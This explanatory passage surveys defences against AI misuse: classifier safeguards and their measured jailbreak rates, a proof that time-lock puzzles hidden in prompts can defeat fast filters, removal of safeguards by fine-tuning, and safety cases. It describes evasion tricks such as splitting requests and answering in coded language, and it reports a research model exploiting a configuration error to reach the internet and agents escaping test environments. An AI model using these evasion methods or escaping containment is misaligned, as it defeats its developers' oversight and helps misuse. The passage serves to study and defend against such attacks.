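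The team then trained cheaper and less strict classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. In an automated test, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% with safety training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers added. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The test used a fixed set of attacks, although some of them were designed to get past classifiers.

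Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the prompts that participants had written:

| Safeguards | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Safety training | 14 |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2 |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5 |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. The test probably understates the value of safety training, which seems to contribute very little. The participants were trying to get past classifiers, often by making a forbidden question look innocent, which gives a model less reason to refuse it. This also helps explain why only 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards.

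Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses that came from checking inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. Some attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to an output classifier with no access to the prompt. Such tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. The team addressed these weaknesses with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt.

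This worked better but needed 50% more computation than the old pair. The team reduced the computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The chatbot has already computed these while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier.

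Participants tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table below, a high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation compared with the old pair (%) | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
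| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The savings in computation are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Participants found one high-risk flaw in the final version, in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. If they had found flaws at the same rate as in the two-stage version, the chance of finding at most one in that many attempts would have been nearly half. Even at the old pair's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. Nobody in this programme found a universal jailbreak for either the final or the two-stage version, but experts outside it found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

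Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham's team implemented the old pair themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design explains only a small part of the difference.

Their most useful result for defence in depth is that combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. On real jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were also less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all of them had learned from similar data. A safeguard that needs almost no extra compute can therefore add more protection than one that needs a lot, if it fails on different attacks from the safeguards already in place.

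These classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, so on other subjects a model may depend mainly on its own training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and monitors, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Better classifiers could reduce that rate, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for

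$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

This is the remainder, on division by $n$, after squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of $n$ has to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers doesn't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the factors and can take a shortcut.

For example, let $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 33 gives 16. Someone who knows that $33=3\times11$ can calculate $(3-1)\times(11-1)=20$, divide $2^{10}=1{,}024$ by 20 to get a remainder of 4, and find $2^4=16$ immediately. In a real puzzle, $n$ is too large for anyone else to factor.

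In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially constructed model extracts the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

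Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots behave like them. The researchers reply that seemingly contrived flaws have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

The theorem leaves developers several options. They could use a filter as slow as the model, but this would be expensive, and they would have to make sure that such a capable filter was safe. They could use a filter with access to the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe. The model's activations might reveal the request once it has solved the puzzle, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would detect it. Developers can also train the model to refuse. The constructed model obeys whatever it decodes, but a model with good refusal training might not.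 The theorem is therefore a reason to keep improving the model instead of relying on filters around it, and Ball and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

They also prove a theorem about output filters, which holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of client. If anyone can see from the text that an answer is harmful, an output filter is easy to build and the theorem doesn't apply.

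### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers work only while a company runs the model for its users. With an open-weight model, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the parameters, which users can change.

Very little retraining may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. The model wasn't open-weight, so they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A company can screen the examples customers submit to such a service, or shut the service down, but nobody can do either for a model on a user's own computer.

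Ordinary adversarial training doesn't address this threat because its min-max objective assumes that the attacker can change only the input. An attacker with the model's weights can also change the parameters, so even a perfect solution to the objective would guarantee nothing about the model after retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the limits on safeguarding and monitoring open-weight models as fundamental.

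Filtering the pre-training data should be harder to get around than training the model to withhold knowledge, because the model never learns it. If the school's chatbot had never read about volcanoes, ten sample essays could teach it to write essays on request, but not what a volcano is. A pupil would have to retrain it on texts about volcanoes or paste in an encyclopedia article. Someone who wanted dangerous help from a filtered model would likewise have to find the missing material first, which may be much of the difficulty.

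Filtering training data is most promising for rare, specialised knowledge. It does little against scams, which need only the ability to write a persuasive email. A model that knew nothing about dangerous pathogens would also be less useful to doctors. Filtering doesn't help if the model can look up the missing facts online or learned them from documents the filter missed.

### Safety cases

Since some attacks will get through, developers need a way to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software use a safety case, which Bengio defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product does not exceed a maximum level of risk. The burden of proof is on the developer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause severe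 harm from those based on safeguards that keep a capable model's risk tolerably low.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from a particular kind of misuse above a threshold. The paper considers novices with less than $30,000 who would need weeks or months of help.

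1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make.
2. A red team tries to get answers, and the developer records how much time each member spends for each request that succeeds.
3. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the time an attacker would need to get around them.
4. A mathematical model converts the total delay into an estimate of harm.

The fourth step assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without changing what they ask for. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ extra days, then

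$$p_{\text{with}}\Big(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\Big)=p_{\text{without}}\Big(\frac{r}{Q}\Big)$$

where $p_{\text{with}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(t)$ are the chances of success after $t$ days with and without safeguards.

Suppose a harmful project takes 60 requests at two a day, or 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days, an attacker needs 80 days in total. Suppose also that 100 people a year start such a project, that 20% would persist for 30 days but only 2% for 80, and that 5% of those who finish succeed. The expected number of successes is then one a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The developer subtracts the number expected if the assistant didn't exist, multiplies the result by the harm from each success, and compares it with the threshold.

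A universal jailbreak undermines this calculation because $E(r)$ stops growing once an attacker has one. The single high-risk flaw in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, less than four working days. A novice would probably need longer to find one, but could copy a published jailbreak in minutes.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues also include the developer's response time. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. The risk rises gradually, because people still need time to complete harmful projects, and it passes the threshold after three months. A developer who always repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month therefore keeps the risk below the threshold. To notice such a jailbreak early, the developer keeps the red team working after release and pays outsiders to report new attacks. Rapidly retraining classifiers on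 new jailbreaks could shorten the response time further.

Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The argument fails if a jailbreak lets someone cause great harm within days. It also requires a red team at least as capable as the attackers, and a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. For an open-weight model, the response time is effectively unlimited because the developer can't restrict access. A good safety case makes such assumptions visible, but many of the numbers in it will still be expert guesses.

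OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to the period before release. OpenAI argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

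In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the company's safeguards as model alignment, isolated computing environments, output blocking, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

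In that case, monitoring caught a failure of isolation, which is how defence in depth is meant to work. But one detected failure doesn't show how many went unnoticed. EconoTimes also reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, but a person or a monitor first has to detect the problem.
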